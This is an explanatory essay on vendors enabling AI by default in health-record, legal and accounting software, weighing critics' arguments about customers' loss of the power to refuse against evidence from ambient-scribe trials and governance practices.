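# AI Switched On by Default in Professional Software, and Whether Customers Can Still Refuse It

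## How AI reaches professionals through software they already use

Clinicians, lawyers and accountants do much of their work inside a few large programs. For doctors, the main one is the electronic health record (EHR), the software clinicians use to read and write patient records, orders and messages. Law firms use document systems and research services, and accountants use tax and audit packages. Such a program is an incumbent platform, meaning that a profession already relies on it and would find it costly to leave.

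The makers of these platforms are adding AI to them. Some of it drafts text, such as the ambient scribe, which listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. Some of it works in the background, sorting incoming documents or filling in a field on a form. Vendors often switch it on for every customer and include it in the price. Whether a customer can refuse this AI depends partly on the contract and partly on the technical setup. Both have changed since practices bought their software once and ran it on their own machines.

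### The old route

A practice that wanted an electronic health record system used to run the purchase as a separate project, and US government guidance still describes it that way. *Selecting an EHR System*, a page on the federal health-technology site, recommends forming a committee with someone from every department, including people who will use the software, and sending it on site visits and "test-drives". *What should I include in a vendor RFI/RFP?*, on the same site, covers the tender that follows, in which the practice asks each vendor how it installs the product and trains staff, what the product will cost in total to own, and when it can give a demonstration.

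The contract came next. *EHR Contracts Untangled* (2016), written by lawyers for ONC, the US health-technology office, treated it as the buyer's main protection. It warned that a buyer cannot rely on anything it saw in a demonstration unless the contract expressly promises it. It also recommended an acceptance test, in which the buyer tries the software in a close copy of its working environment, against agreed standards, and the vendor corrects the failures before any patient is involved. It said the contract should also settle who trains the staff.

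None of this guaranteed a good result. The same guide describes a regional health system that rushed the launch of a new record system, consulted clinicians too little and trained staff poorly. Orders went missing, medication errors followed, and the chief executive and the chief information officer resigned. Still, the old route required the buyer's approval at several points before anything could go ahead.

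### The new route

Most of those points disappear when a practice rents its software over the internet, an arrangement called software as a service (SaaS). A new AI feature then travels roughly like this:

1. The vendor's engineers add the code to the running service. Customers install nothing. The feature may stay invisible at first behind a feature flag, a setting that shows or hides a function that is already in place.
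2. The vendor turns the feature on for a small group of users with a high tolerance for risk, watches for faults, and widens the release in stages, or "rings", until everyone has it. Microsoft's *Safe deployment practices* recommends this sequence to developers.
3. The customer's administrator, the person who manages the software for the organisation, may get a notice. Some vendors do this with care: athenahealth's *New athenaOne features arrive in Spring 2026 release* (2026) promises medical practices advance warning and training material.
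4. The feature takes whatever setting the vendor chose as the default. If that setting is "on" and the administrator does nothing, the feature is live.
5. The professional opens the program and finds a new button, or a draft already sitting in the box. With background AI there may be nothing to see.

*When Your SaaS Vendor Becomes an AI Company Overnight*, from the US law firm Shumaker, describes AI arriving through a product update or revised terms of service, often with no amendment to the contract. The vendor may not need an amendment, because the original terms can include a right to modify the platform. A clause that lets the vendor use data to "improve services", which looked harmless when the software followed fixed rules, may now permit the vendor to train a model on the customer's files. Shumaker advises customers to negotiate for written notice of any AI feature that will process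 their data, with time to evaluate it and a right to leave. Customers large enough to get these terms would regain one of the points at which they could previously refuse a change.

*The Importance of Opting In*, a post from Internet & Technology Law, argues that vendors have reversed the usual order for business software, in which an administrator approves a feature before it goes live. In the post's hypothetical example, an associate at a consulting firm finds an "AI Assist" button one morning, tries it, and sends a client tax advice based on outdated rules. The post names no vendor that released a feature this way, so it illustrates the risk but does not show how often such errors happen.

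Renewal is the last step, and the one that involves money. Enterprise Connect's *Do We Really Need AI in Every SaaS Application* advises buyers to ask first whether they can still get the product without the AI. According to the article, they can in a few cases because the vendor sells the AI as an add-on, but in most cases the vendor has moved AI into a new tier and stopped selling the old one. This claim is about business software in general, and health records or tax software could differ.

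### One copy, many customers

Vendors can add AI to software that professionals already use because most vendors no longer ship separate copies. *The NIST Definition of Cloud Computing* (Mell and Grance, 2011) became the US government's standard description of cloud computing. Under its definition of software as a service, customers use the provider's application on the provider's machines. They don't control the machines or "even individual application capabilities", except possibly some limited settings. The service is also multi-tenant, meaning that many customers, or tenants, share the same pooled resources.

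In the purest form of multi-tenant software, every customer uses the same running copy, or instance, of the program. In Fierce Healthcare's *How athenahealth is approaching AI for physician practices as tech innovation accelerates*, athenahealth's chief executive said that all its practices are on the same instance, so new code reaches more than 160,000 providers at once.

There are good reasons to build software like this. When someone finds a security hole, the vendor has to fix it in every old version it still supports, and a clinic that never updates leaves patient records exposed through holes that other people know how to exploit. Microsoft, in its guidance for companies that build shared software, observes that customers left to set their own pace might never update. It advises letting them opt out of an update temporarily but not permanently.

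Vendors can run the same code for every customer and still give them different features. *How do you support the need for tenant-specific customizations?*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises vendors to run a single deployment for everyone and use feature flags to turn functions on or off for each customer, either centrally or according to the plan the customer bought. A vendor that can deliver an AI feature to every clinic on the same morning can therefore also leave it off in any one of them. Where there is no off switch, the vendor most likely chose not to offer one. That choice may be defensible, because switches cost money to build and test, and if an AI sorter has replaced an older one, turning it off might leave documents unsorted.

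Some vendors leave more of the timing to the customer. Large hospitals that use Epic, the leading American health records vendor, are the usual example. Northwestern Medicine's *Epic news and insights June 2025* (2025) told staff that the system would move to Epic's February version on 22 June. Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems begin activating Epic’s new features* reported that Penn State Health was still deciding which AI tools to deploy on its first day. When Epic moved to quarterly upgrades, Lichte saw a risk, in *EHR upgrades will be on everyone's mind this August*, that some organisations would leave new features off.

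### What an administrator's settings can do

An administrator can do little more than choose among the settings the vendor has built. Many professional firms depend on Microsoft 365, the office suite that includes Word, Outlook and Excel, and its administrator settings are unusually well documented.

In April 2026 Microsoft (2026) announced three release tracks, which would apply first to features of Copilot, its AI assistant. Frontier gives volunteers early access. Standard, the default, delivers a feature as soon as it is generally available. Deferred delivers it 30 days later. Barber, a manager on the company's change-management team, explained that AI features were arriving faster than traditional processes for managing change could handle.

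Thirty days is enough to run a test or write a policy. If Microsoft withdraws a faulty feature in that time, deferred users never receive it. But the limits are tight, as Microsoft sets out in its answers to administrators:

- Deferral covers only major features that Microsoft has marked as eligible. Everything else arrives on the normal date.
- An administrator cannot defer one feature and accept another.
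- Some changes apply to a whole organisation at once, whatever track its users are on.
- Switches for individual features exist "when available".

The deferred track only delays a feature, so a firm that wants to refuse it outright needs one of those individual switches. Even after an administrator blocks Copilot Chat, according to Microsoft, staff still see it in the app's menu and get a message that it is unavailable when they open it.

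### Default-on, bundled, tied

Default-on, opt-in and opt-out describe settings, while bundling and tying describe how a vendor sells its products. People often use these terms interchangeably.

A default-on feature is opt-out, meaning it is active unless someone switches it off. An opt-in feature stays off until the user agrees to it. Microsoft's Frontier track is opt-in, since nobody gets an unfinished feature without joining. The practical difference is that to opt out of something, "you have to know it's there", as the privacy activist Thorin Klosowski put it in a remark quoted by Internet & Technology Law.

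A feature that is on by default can be easy to remove. Microsoft (2025) scheduled its Copilot app to install itself on Windows computers that have its office suite, most recently between mid-June and mid-July 2026, unless an administrator opted out. Customers in the European Economic Area were exempt. Elsewhere, a user can uninstall the app, and Microsoft says it will not reinstall itself.

Bundling means selling AI and existing software for a single price, as athenahealth did when it gave all its customers new AI features at no additional charge. A bundled feature may still be off by default. For example, a tax package's new price might include an AI reviewer that stays off until a partner at the firm enables it, so the firm pays for the AI but doesn't have to use it.

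Tying means selling a product only to customers who also take a second one. A vendor would be tying if it sold its electronic filing module only to firms that also subscribed to its AI assistant. Bundling differs because the vendor can still sell the product without AI alongside the package. Once the vendor retires that version, the bundle feels much like a tie to the customer, regardless of how competition law classifies it.

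### Four kinds of refusal

Whether customers can refuse AI features has at least four answers, because four different people may be the ones refusing. Alder Street, a clinic invented for illustration, has three doctors, a nurse and a practice manager who also looks after the software. It has used the same cloud-based EHR for nine years. This spring the vendor added three features, all switched on by default: an ambient scribe, a tool that puts an AI summary at the top of each patient's chart, and a sorter that reads and files incoming faxes.

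Refusal at purchase means buying or renewing the software without the AI. When Alder Street's contract runs out, the manager asks for last year's plan, but the vendor has withdrawn it. Moving nine years of records to a competitor would take months, and the competitor's product has AI in it too. The clinic renews because it has no affordable way to refuse the AI at purchase.

Refusal by the administrator means switching the AI off for all of an organisation's staff. The clinic's manager can switch off the scribe and the summaries but not the fax sorter, and turns off the summaries because the doctors don't trust them.

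Refusal in use means that an individual professional leaves the AI unused while it stays switched on. At Alder Street, one doctor runs the scribe at every visit, while another never starts it and types her own notes, and nobody minds. She can't refuse the sorter this way, because the faxes reach her already filed. The summaries would have fallen between these two cases if they had stayed on. She could have decided to ignore them, but it is hard to avoid reading a paragraph at the top of the page.

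Refusal by the person served means that a patient or client declines to have AI used in their case. This only works if someone at the clinic or firm can carry it out. If a patient asks the first doctor not to record the visit, the doctor can turn the scribe off and type. If the same patient asks that no AI read the letter coming from the hospital, the clinic can't comply, because it has no way to keep the AI sorter from reading any letter. The patient will probably never ask, because they have no reason to suspect that the sorter exists.

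### Why these three professions

Many businesses get AI they did not order. Doctors, lawyers and accountants differ from most of them because they owe duties to particular patients or clients, hold records those people gave them in confidence, and are responsible for the work they sign, even if AI drafted it.

Morgan Lewis' *Negotiating AI Provisions in Commercial and Technology Contracts* (2026) describes a typical agreement in which the vendor maintains the model and caps its own liability, and the customer is responsible for how it uses the tool. The law firm thinks this framework is under pressure. A decade ago, ONC recommended that health records contracts make whoever has most control over a safety risk responsible for preventing it. The typical agreement fits that principle poorly when AI is on by default, because the vendor controls the model and when it arrives, while the doctor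 signs the note.

Professionals protect themselves from AI errors by checking its work, but checking can fail in two ways. Automation complacency is checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. For example, a doctor might read every line of an AI scribe's drafts in the first week but only skim them by the tenth, even though the drafts are wrong as often as before. Automation bias is following a wrong automated suggestion, or missing a problem because the system did not flag it. An accountant might accept the wrong category for an expense because the software proposed it, or overlook a missing form because no warning appeared.

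Informed consent protects patients and clients. It is agreement given freely by someone who understands what is proposed and could have said no. If Alder Street had every patient sign a form explaining its fax sorter, the patients would be informed, but they would not have consented in this sense, because the sorter would read their letters whether they signed or not.

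## The case that default-on AI takes away the power to refuse

Critics of default-on AI want vendors to ask before they switch a feature on. Their demand reached a wide audience in July 2026, when Meta released an image generator that let people put the likeness of any adult with a public Instagram account into AI pictures. Axios' *Meta's new AI image maker draws fire over consent* (2026) described the dispute as being over whether companies should get consent first or people should have to opt out. WIRED published an essay that month in favour of making AI features opt-in, and its service writer, Reece Rogers, discussed the question on the radio programme Here & Now (WBUR's *Opt in or opt out?*, 2026).

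Some professionals make the same demand about the software they work in, and bookkeepers are probably the angriest. In *How can I turn off AI in quickbooks*, a thread on Intuit's forum for its bookkeeping software, QuickBooks, the user Barbara-Bales called the AI intrusive and asked how to get rid of it. Another user, whose invoices often need a court's approval, asked whether the AI was going to send collection notices to a judge. A bookkeeper's petition, *Stop Constant UI Changes & AI Push in QuickBooks*, asks Intuit to make AI optional and says its supporters are not against AI. The petition states the position clearly, but it had only 79 signatures, so it is poor evidence of how many accountants agree.

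Danish family doctors interviewed for *The Perceptions of Potential Prerequisites for Artificial Intelligence in Danish General Practice* asked for something similar in calmer terms. They wanted AI inside the health record, but as a tool they could open on demand and switch off whenever they liked. In law, the published objections mostly concern market power and sales terms.

### Impossible, or only difficult

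Some critics make the strong claim that customers cannot refuse default-on AI, while others make the weaker claim that refusing takes so much effort, knowledge or money that few people manage it. A working off switch disproves the strong claim for that product, but not the weaker one.

QuickBooks users make the strong claim that default-on AI takes away their power to refuse it, and Intuit's own staff have backed them up. One employee wrote in the thread that there was no "option to permanently disable the AI features". When Erin-Bennett asked to turn them all off in *Is there a way to disable AI features?*, another employee replied that this "is not supported".

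In *Can Anyone Meaningfully Opt-Out of an AI-Driven Future?*, the ethicist Kane (2026) comes close to claiming that refusal is impossible, calling meaningful opt-out "virtually non-existent". But Kane is describing unregulated consumer apps and digital services, which are very different from a hospital's record system. In *From “Surprise and Delight” to “Startle and Dismay”*, Raicu says that Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, cannot be turned off. Raicu says only that AI in familiar products generally often comes without an easy way to turn it off.

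Others make the weak claim in strong language. In *How to wipe AI from your life* (Schulz, 2026), the AI lecturer Andrew Lensen says AI tools are "being forced on us", but he expects to find settings for disabling them "somewhere buried". Mozilla's chief executive, Enzor-DeMeo (2026), writes in *Trust is earned. Consent is asked. AI skipped both* that companies are "forcing AI on users". Mozilla's own browser, Firefox, has a switch that turns off all its AI, so the strong claim can't be true of every product.

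*How to Opt Out of AI Tools or Training* (2026), by the digital-rights group EFF, says people should always be able to keep their data out of AI training, but says only that it would "really be nice" if they could remove unwanted AI features. EFF is firmer about encrypted messages, saying users must have an accessible way to disable the AI's access.

### The argument

Put together, the critics' objections form an argument with five premises:

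1. Professionals cannot easily leave an incumbent platform.
2. The AI now comes inside that platform.
3. The off switch is missing, hidden, costly or temporary.
4. So continued use does not show that professionals agree to the AI.
5. Refusal was one of the checks on unsafe products, so losing it weakens oversight.

Facts about products and contracts can establish whether customers can leave, how the AI reaches them and whether they can switch it off. The claim about agreement is an inference from those facts. The claim about oversight needs separate support, because customers could also lose the ability to refuse a safe product.

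### Leaving the platform

The first premise can be true even if competitors exist. Either obstacle that Alder Street met, the cost of moving or the AI in the competitor's product, would be enough to make it true.

Legal research shows how the losses from refusing a product can add up. Blakely's *Gatekeepers of Law* traces the dominance of two services, Westlaw and LexisNexis, to mergers in the 1990s. In 2018, American law librarians, who buy these services for their firms, objected to what was in effect the tying of LexisNexis products. According to The Texas Lawbook, a firm that relied on Westlaw and turned down Lexis Advance, the main LexisNexis research product, would also lose legal news and surveys of large law firms that it could not get elsewhere.

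Many of the people who object are also employees of the customer, so they can't leave the platform without leaving their job. One QuickBooks user wrote that most people at their level have to use the program for work and had no say in choosing it.

The obvious objection is that some customers do leave. A user in *How do I permanently opt out of the AI assistant idiocy?*, also on Intuit's forum, was looking for another platform, and the petition warns that staying is getting harder to justify. The critics can reply that moving counts as refusal only if the new platform has no AI or lets customers turn it off. They can also point out that it was once much easier to keep using an old version. Another user in the same thread had bought the 2014 desktop version of QuickBooks and, by not upgrading, could refuse every new feature until 2022, when the old version kept crashing on new computers.

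To test this premise, a researcher would need to know how many practices switch platforms after a vendor adds AI, how much switching costs them, and whether they could have bought a comparable product without AI.

### When complaint works

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman described two things customers can do when a product gets worse. They can stop buying it, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Loyalty keeps some customers from leaving at once, which gives complaints time to work. Exit requires no organising, since the vendor sees its sales fall. Voice takes time, and it fails if nobody acts on it. But when customers have no exit, voice is "the only way in which dissatisfied customers or members can react", as quoted in strategy+business' *Exit strategies*.

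A clinic that dislikes AI summaries can't avoid them by changing suppliers if every EHR it can afford includes them. It is in the same position as a driver if all the big car makers sell unsafe cars. Switching brands doesn't help, so drivers have to press for safer cars together.

Political scientists disagree about whether complaint can work without the threat of leaving. Some have built formal models in which it can't, because an organisation has no reason to listen to people who can't leave. *Taking Voice Seriously* argues instead that leaders respond when members can leave easily, and also when members can't leave at all and therefore organise. Leaders respond least when only some members can leave and the rest lose their most active allies.

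The record of complaints about AI fits this fairly well. According to the Identity Theft Resource Center's *Ex-Muse Me?* (2026), Meta launched the Instagram feature on 7 July and removed it on 10 July. Its critics included people who represent celebrities, and Instagram's users can leave without moving any client records. Mozilla rushed out its off switch after a backlash, and changing browsers takes minutes. In *Damn it, they're good*, Wachter, a physician, credits Epic with improving its record system in response to feedback. Epic's customers include hospital systems so large that a vendor would fear losing them.

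Bookkeepers have had less success. Intuit employees thanked users in the thread Barbara-Bales started and directed them to a feedback form. One user replied that they had sent that feedback frequently. These small customers complain one at a time, and some can leave, so they may be among the customers for whom complaining works worst.

Law librarians are better organised. A committee of their American association holds a call with LexisNexis twice a year, and Simon (2026) reports that the December 2025 call covered the company's first autonomous legal AI agent. But these calls do not give the librarians bargaining power. When the committee raised the 2018 tie, the association called the company's response "vague, incomplete, and unsatisfactory" (LawNext, 2018). Jinfo's *Legal AI alliances* (2025) advises law firms to give their complaints some financial weight by negotiating discounts or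 credits that the publisher owes when its AI invents citations or exceeds an agreed error rate.

Hirschman also described a "lazy monopoly", which may prefer to let its loudest critics go. In a passage that Washington Monthly quotes, he wrote that those in charge may want "some limited opportunities for exit" for people whose complaints are uncomfortable. An obscure off switch could have this effect even if nobody intended it, because the most determined users would find it and stop complaining while everyone else kept the default.

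### AI inside the platform

The second premise is about how customers get the AI, and it is best documented in health care. Idem Labs' *Activated, Not Audited* (2026) attributes 70 to 80 percent of AI deployments to features that ship with the EHR contract. Idem Labs counts seven reviews for a tool that a hospital buys separately, most of which do not happen when the hospital activates a tool already in its contract. Idem Labs sells audits of clinical AI, so it has an interest in finding this gap.

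The percentage is also easy to misread. Idem Labs calls these deployments "default activations", but it describes Epic's features as included in the standard contract and inactive until the hospital turns them on through its own process. The features are bundled, but the setting is close to opt-in. A hospital committee that decides which features to turn on, and for which specialties, can still refuse them at the administrator level.

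Critics reply that the committee is choosing among features the hospital has already paid for, and that nobody has tested them as a buyer would. A small practice may not have a committee.

Reviewing a product at purchase isn't enough if the product keeps changing. CRIV's *AALL 2025 Presentation Recap* (2025), from the law librarians' committee, reports that vendors update AI products so often that librarians can feel overwhelmed just deciding when to tell their colleagues. Publishers also control the material that legal AI depends on. According to Jinfo, large law firms have asked to license that content for use in their own AI systems, and vendors keep refusing. Such a firm can turn down the publisher's AI, but it can't use a different AI on the same content.

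How common all this is depends on default settings and contract terms, which vendors' release notes and customers' agreements would show.

### The off switch

The third premise allows for four different faults, and a product needs only one of them.

HeinOnline, a legal research database, tells customers that neither individual users nor institutions can disable its AI summaries of journal articles. *Imposing AI* (2025), a study of design that pushes people towards AI, found that users of the exercise app Strava also could not turn off its AI comments when they were introduced. The study classes AI that is on by default and hard to remove under "Bad Defaults", a known type of deceptive design in which the preset option works against the user.

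Other switches exist but are hard to find or use. Consumer Reports found that some Windows users could uninstall Microsoft's Copilot easily, while others had to edit the operating system's configuration. People on a work computer might have to ask an administrator. The option to buy software without AI can be hidden too. Australia's consumer regulator took Microsoft to court, alleging that the company had not told subscribers about a plan without AI.

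Customers may also have to refuse more than once. Vargas (2026), in *Every app on my phone has decided I need AI*, complains that software that is supposed to understand people still "can't remember when we've said no". QuickBooks users describe repeatedly closing the same AI prompts.

Intuit's forum also contains the best evidence against the premise. In *How do I turn off AI on my QuickBooks Online account?*, someone replying to kat97 explains that users can remove the AI that categorises transactions by opting out of the new banking page, and can also turn off the payroll agent. The employees who told other users that they could not disable the AI may have been answering at a different time or about different features. Critics could fairly respond that a switch is hidden if the vendor's staff do not mention it to people who ask.

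Intuit also said that users could minimise or disregard the AI. That is reasonable advice for a HeinOnline summary, which a researcher can skip, but it is much less helpful when the AI acts by itself. One QuickBooks user blamed the AI for marking five unpaid invoices as paid, and another for filing a fuel receipt under an insurance company they had never used. Neither user could be sure of the cause, but if they were right, disregarding the AI would leave the errors in the accounts.

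Anyone can check this premise one product at a time by finding out who has access to the switch, what it turns off, and whether the setting stays the same after the next update.

### Use without agreement

The fourth premise is only that the number of people using the AI is a poor measure of how many want it when customers can't leave or switch it off. This doesn't show that users object, since people can be content with something they had no chance to refuse.

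Kane judges agreement by the standard of informed consent in research, where volunteers can almost always withdraw later. By that standard, Kane finds the two usual ways of withdrawing inadequate. A person who turns off location tracking in one app still has it on in another, and a person who gives up smartphones loses touch with their community. The equivalent for a doctor would be to stop using the health record, which in most clinics would mean leaving the job.

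Anil Dash, who shares many of the critics' concerns, accepts that much of AI's adoption may be due to default bundling, but points out that AI apps top the app stores nearly every day because individuals choose to download them (quoted in Willison, 2025). Mozilla's experience supports him, since very few Firefox users turned the AI off once they could. Enzor-DeMeo says this shouldn't be mistaken for affection for AI, and thinks the option to turn it off matters even to people who never use that option. The critics can also answer that a lawyer who downloads a chatbot at home has not agreed to let one read clients' files at work.

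Patients have less direct control over the AI than the professionals who use it. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* argues that a right to refuse is meaningful only if the patient can get reasonable care without the AI. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of official guidance on ambient scribes, found that the guidance specifies notice more consistently than consent. Australian guidance, for example, lets clinics disclose a scribe with a poster in the waiting room, which informs patients without asking for their consent. The analysis also found that the guidance does not fully settle who does the extra work when a patient refuses.

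*Patient Refusal of LLM-Assisted Care* argues that the case for refusal is strongest where AI threatens privacy or human oversight, and weaker where a hospital would have to maintain separate staff or systems for patients who refuse. On this view, a patient can fairly ask a doctor to type the note themselves, but asking for an entire record system without AI is probably too much.

The best way to test whether users agree to a default-on feature would be to offer it to two similar groups, switched off at first for one and switched on for the other. If nearly everyone who left it on would also have turned it on themselves, the critics would still be right about consent, but the problem would affect few people.

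### Refusal as a check on safety

To support the fifth premise, critics need to show that refusals used to stop or correct unsafe products, and that nothing else now does this as well. A refusal can serve three separate functions, which are protecting one clinic's patients, alerting the vendor to a fault and costing the vendor a sale. Idem Labs, which sells the independent audits it recommends as a remedy, argues that when hospitals activate AI without a purchase review, no later review takes its place.

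Refusal was probably never much of a safeguard. The regional health system in the US government's contract guide was free to turn down its new records system, but still launched one that lost orders. More recently, Ontario's Auditor General examined 20 AI scribe vendors already approved for use by the province's doctors. According to Idem Labs' summary of the findings, all 20 products made errors, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. Buyers who can't detect such errors won't refuse a product because of them. A vendor that runs one copy of its software for all customers can also fix a fault for all of them at once, including those who never noticed it.

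Critics reasonably answer that doctors may discover problems after a month of use that no committee could have seen in a demonstration, and that they need to be able to stop at that point. Default-on AI without an off switch would take away customers' power to refuse just when they have learned enough to use that power well. Complaints alone are not enough to establish whether this has made care or advice less safe. That would also require cases in which a vendor fixed or withdrew a product because customers refused it, and error rates for the same feature with and without a working off switch.

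## The case that default-on AI is acceptable or better

Default-on AI has two main groups of defenders. Vendors and many of their users say that built-in AI helps professionals, that nobody has to use it, and that including it in the price brings it to small practices that couldn't buy it separately. Some hospital technology leaders argue instead that the default matters less than governance, by which they mean evaluating AI tools, configuring them and monitoring the results. They say a hospital that does this is in control whatever setting the vendor chose, even if it finds half the tools useless.

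### AI without a separate purchase

Pennic (2026) reports in *How athenaOne’s Native Ambient AI Saves Two Workdays Monthly Per Clinician* that athenahealth has extended its ambient scribe to more than 170,000 clinicians at no extra charge. The company's figures show its AI saving almost six minutes per visit on preparing and writing up the chart, or more than two workdays a month. Lynn Joffe, who owns a family practice in Colorado, said she now finishes more charts on the same day and can give patients more of her attention.

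Practices like Joffe's are central to the vendors' case. Separate scribes often have a monthly fee for each user, and Mitchell (2026), in *Berta, an Open-Source, Modular AI Scribe for Clinical Documentation*, puts the lowest commercial price at US$99. Somebody at the practice also has to choose the product and connect it to the health record. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that hospitals in larger systems were 16 percentage points more likely than independent ones to use generative AI, the kind that writes text. Hospitals with high profit margins were also more likely to use it. Money and staff probably matter at least as much to a three-doctor clinic.

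Built-in AI is also convenient. In *‘This isn’t just hype’* (Becker's Hospital Review), Sha Edathumparampil of Baptist Health South Florida welcomed Epic's new tools because clinicians wouldn't have to open several applications.

The best argument for switching AI on by default is that busy people rarely explore settings menus. If a feature helps most of those who try it, leaving it off deprives people who would have liked it but never find it. When it is on, those who dislike it can ignore it. Many employers enrol staff in pensions automatically for the same reason. The argument works only if the feature helps most people who try it and is easy to ignore.

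Critics also reply that "no extra charge" describes only the current bill, and that a practice that never uses the scribe could still pay for it at the next renewal. In Becker's Hospital Review's *Health systems navigate Epic’s growing AI portfolio*, Chris Belmont, interim chief information officer at Tallahassee Memorial HealthCare in Florida, admires Epic's AI but expects the company to recover its investment somehow, at a cost that could be significant for some hospitals.

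### What the trials of ambient scribes found

The best evidence that AI helps professionals comes from randomised trials of ambient scribes. In *Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), researchers at UCLA randomly assigned 238 outpatient physicians to use Microsoft's DAX Copilot, use its competitor Nabla, or work as usual. After two months, Nabla users had cut the time they spent writing notes by 9.5 percent compared with the control group. DAX users showed no significant change.

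The doctors' reports of how they felt were more favourable. On a 400-point scale of task load, DAX users improved by about 40 points and Nabla users by about 32. On a scale from 0 to 4, work exhaustion fell by 0.32 points for DAX users and 0.23 for Nabla users. Both Nabla results narrowly missed statistical significance. Doctors said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally".

Low use may have hidden part of the benefit of AI scribes. Doctors used them at only about a third of visits, and roughly 15 percent of doctors given one never used it, according to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026).

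A smaller trial at UW Health, the University of Wisconsin's health system, found a larger saving. All 66 practitioners eventually received a scribe, but the researchers randomised when each one started, and those still waiting served as the comparison group. Consultant360's *Ambient AI Scribes Linked to Lower Work Exhaustion in Multistate Pragmatic Trial* reports that documentation time fell by about 22 minutes (0.36 hours) a day. The practitioners also felt less exhausted, though their professional fulfilment didn't rise significantly. *A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) discloses that the AI company provided no funding.

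In *Comparing ambient scribes* (Chowdhury, Casey and colleagues, 2026), 160 volunteers tried two scribes in random order. Burnout scores fell with both, but the trial compared the scribes only with each other, so it can't show how much of the fall they caused. Neither scribe did much to reduce "pajama time", the work on records that doctors do outside their scheduled hours.

Larger studies without randomisation also found modest time savings. HealthDay's *AI scribe use modestly reduces clinical documentation time* (2026) describes a comparison of 8,581 clinicians at five academic institutions, in which those who adopted a scribe handled about one extra visit every two weeks. *Emergency Department-Centered Digital Health Transformation* reports that they also spent 13.4 fewer minutes in the health record per eight hours of scheduled appointments. Rebecca Mishuris, the study's senior author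 and chief health information officer at Mass General Brigham, said in the health system's *AI scribes linked to modest reductions in EHR documentation time* that such savings are "unlikely to fully account for changes in burnout".

The most striking burnout figure comes from *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, which followed 263 clinicians in six health systems without a control group. The share with burnout fell from 51.9 to 38.8 percent after 30 days, but nobody can tell how much of that drop came from enthusiasm for a new tool. Randomised trials have a milder version of this problem, because doctors know whether they have a scribe and may feel better partly because they expect to.

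Doctors are also poor judges of the time they save. *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap* cites a study of 252 physicians, of whom 86.5 percent thought their documentation time had fallen. Their perceptions had no overall association with what the software logged.

Combining the studies leaves a lot of uncertainty. *Cognitive Workload and Mental Burden in Health Care Professionals Interacting With AI*, a meta-analysis, rates the evidence for time savings as low in certainty, and its estimate is compatible with either a large saving or an increase in time spent. For burnout, the range of effects predicted for a new setting includes no effect. *Beyond Time Saved* cites a more favourable analysis of 14 studies, in which scribes moderately reduced documentation workload, but most of those studies were of low quality.

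Scribes probably save some doctors a little time and make the work feel lighter, but athenahealth's figure of two workdays a month looks high. A clinician working 20 days a month would save about seven hours at the Wisconsin rate, less than half as much, although athenahealth's figure includes time spent preparing charts as well as writing them up.

### Features that write without being asked

A scribe is among the easiest AI features to refuse. The UCLA doctors left theirs off at two out of three visits. The critics' argument applies better to a feature like Epic's chart summaries, which the record system can produce without the clinician asking for them.

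UCLA also tested those summaries. Yesil Science's *Clinicians reject AI tool despite lower burnout* (2026) describes a 90-day randomised trial with 284 clinicians, for whom the system generated 74,474 summaries. Clinicians interacted with 14.2 percent of them, and the rate halved between the first month and the third. The summaries saved 1.2 seconds each time a clinician worked on a chart. More than half of users raised concerns about inaccurate information or the tool's limits. Even so, task load fell by 27.4 points on the 400-point scale, and burnout fell slightly.

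Oddly, the tool made clinicians feel better even though they ignored most of what it wrote. A few summaries of very long charts might have provided most of the benefit, or the clinicians might have reported an improvement because they expected one. Either way, the trial supports the vendors' claim that nobody is forced to use such a feature. The results on switching it on by default are more mixed. Most clinicians used the tool, and 66.2 percent were still active users at the end, but even with the summaries ready, they used only a small share of them.

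Other features may create work. Patient Care Online's *AI Drafts for Patient Portal Replies* (2026) reports on a Dartmouth-led analysis of more than 146,000 primary care conversations, which found that AI drafts of replies to patients often missed clinical context and could add to doctors' editing. A vendor might ship a scribe, a summary tool and a reply drafter in one update, and good results for the scribe would not be evidence about the other two, let alone about an AI reviewer in a tax package.

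### Staff who bring their own AI

Some defenders of built-in AI argue that if an employer refuses it and provides no approved tool, staff may paste patient records into whatever chatbot they use at home. The employer then can't see what happens to the data. People in the industry call this unapproved use shadow AI.

Wolters Kluwer Health surveyed 518 American health care workers in December 2025. Fierce Healthcare's *57% of healthcare professionals have encountered or used unauthorized AI tools* reports that 17 percent of respondents, and 15 percent of the doctors, admitted using an unauthorised AI tool at work. One in ten had used one for direct patient care. Wolters Kluwer sells AI to health care organisations, so it benefits if they decide to buy an approved tool, but the survey shows that unapproved use is common enough to take seriously.

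The reasons staff gave support the argument less clearly. Among providers who had used unapproved tools, 45 percent said they wanted a faster workflow, and more than 25 percent cited curiosity or experimentation, according to Healthcare Dive. Another 27 percent said either that the tool worked better or that they had no approved one. Wolters Kluwer (2026) reports that 24 percent mainly wanted better functionality than the approved tools offered. If both reports describe the same answers, only about 3 percent gave the lack of an approved tool as their main reason. These percentages are rough because they describe a few dozen people, and some of those who wanted a faster workflow may also have had no approved tool. Still, many of these workers seem to have had approved AI and preferred something else.

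At most, the survey supports making a good tool available, which a hospital could do with an opt-in scribe that any doctor can turn on. Justifying default-on would require evidence that staff use fewer outside tools when the approved one is already on than when they have to switch it on themselves. Default-on could also fail to reduce outside use, because a doctor who distrusts the built-in summary might paste the chart into a chatbot to get a better one.

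The argument is more persuasive against an administrator who switches off every AI feature and offers no alternative. The administrator would then control only the AI inside the platform.

### Governance instead of defaults

Michael Pfeffer, chief information officer at Stanford Health Care, likes how deeply Epic has built AI into its software, but Stanford doesn't accept the tools as a package. Stanford reviews them for fairness, usefulness and reliability, and several committees decide which ones are worth having and when, according to Becker's Hospital Review's article on Epic's AI portfolio. Stanford has also weighed Epic's built-in AI against ChatEHR, its own AI tool for working with patient charts, according to the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2026).

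Supporters of default-on AI can point out that a feature that is off by default is no safer than one that is on by default if someone switches it on without testing it. The AI scribes that made errors in Ontario were all on an approved list. Critics mainly want vendors to ask customers first, but that would not have caught those errors.

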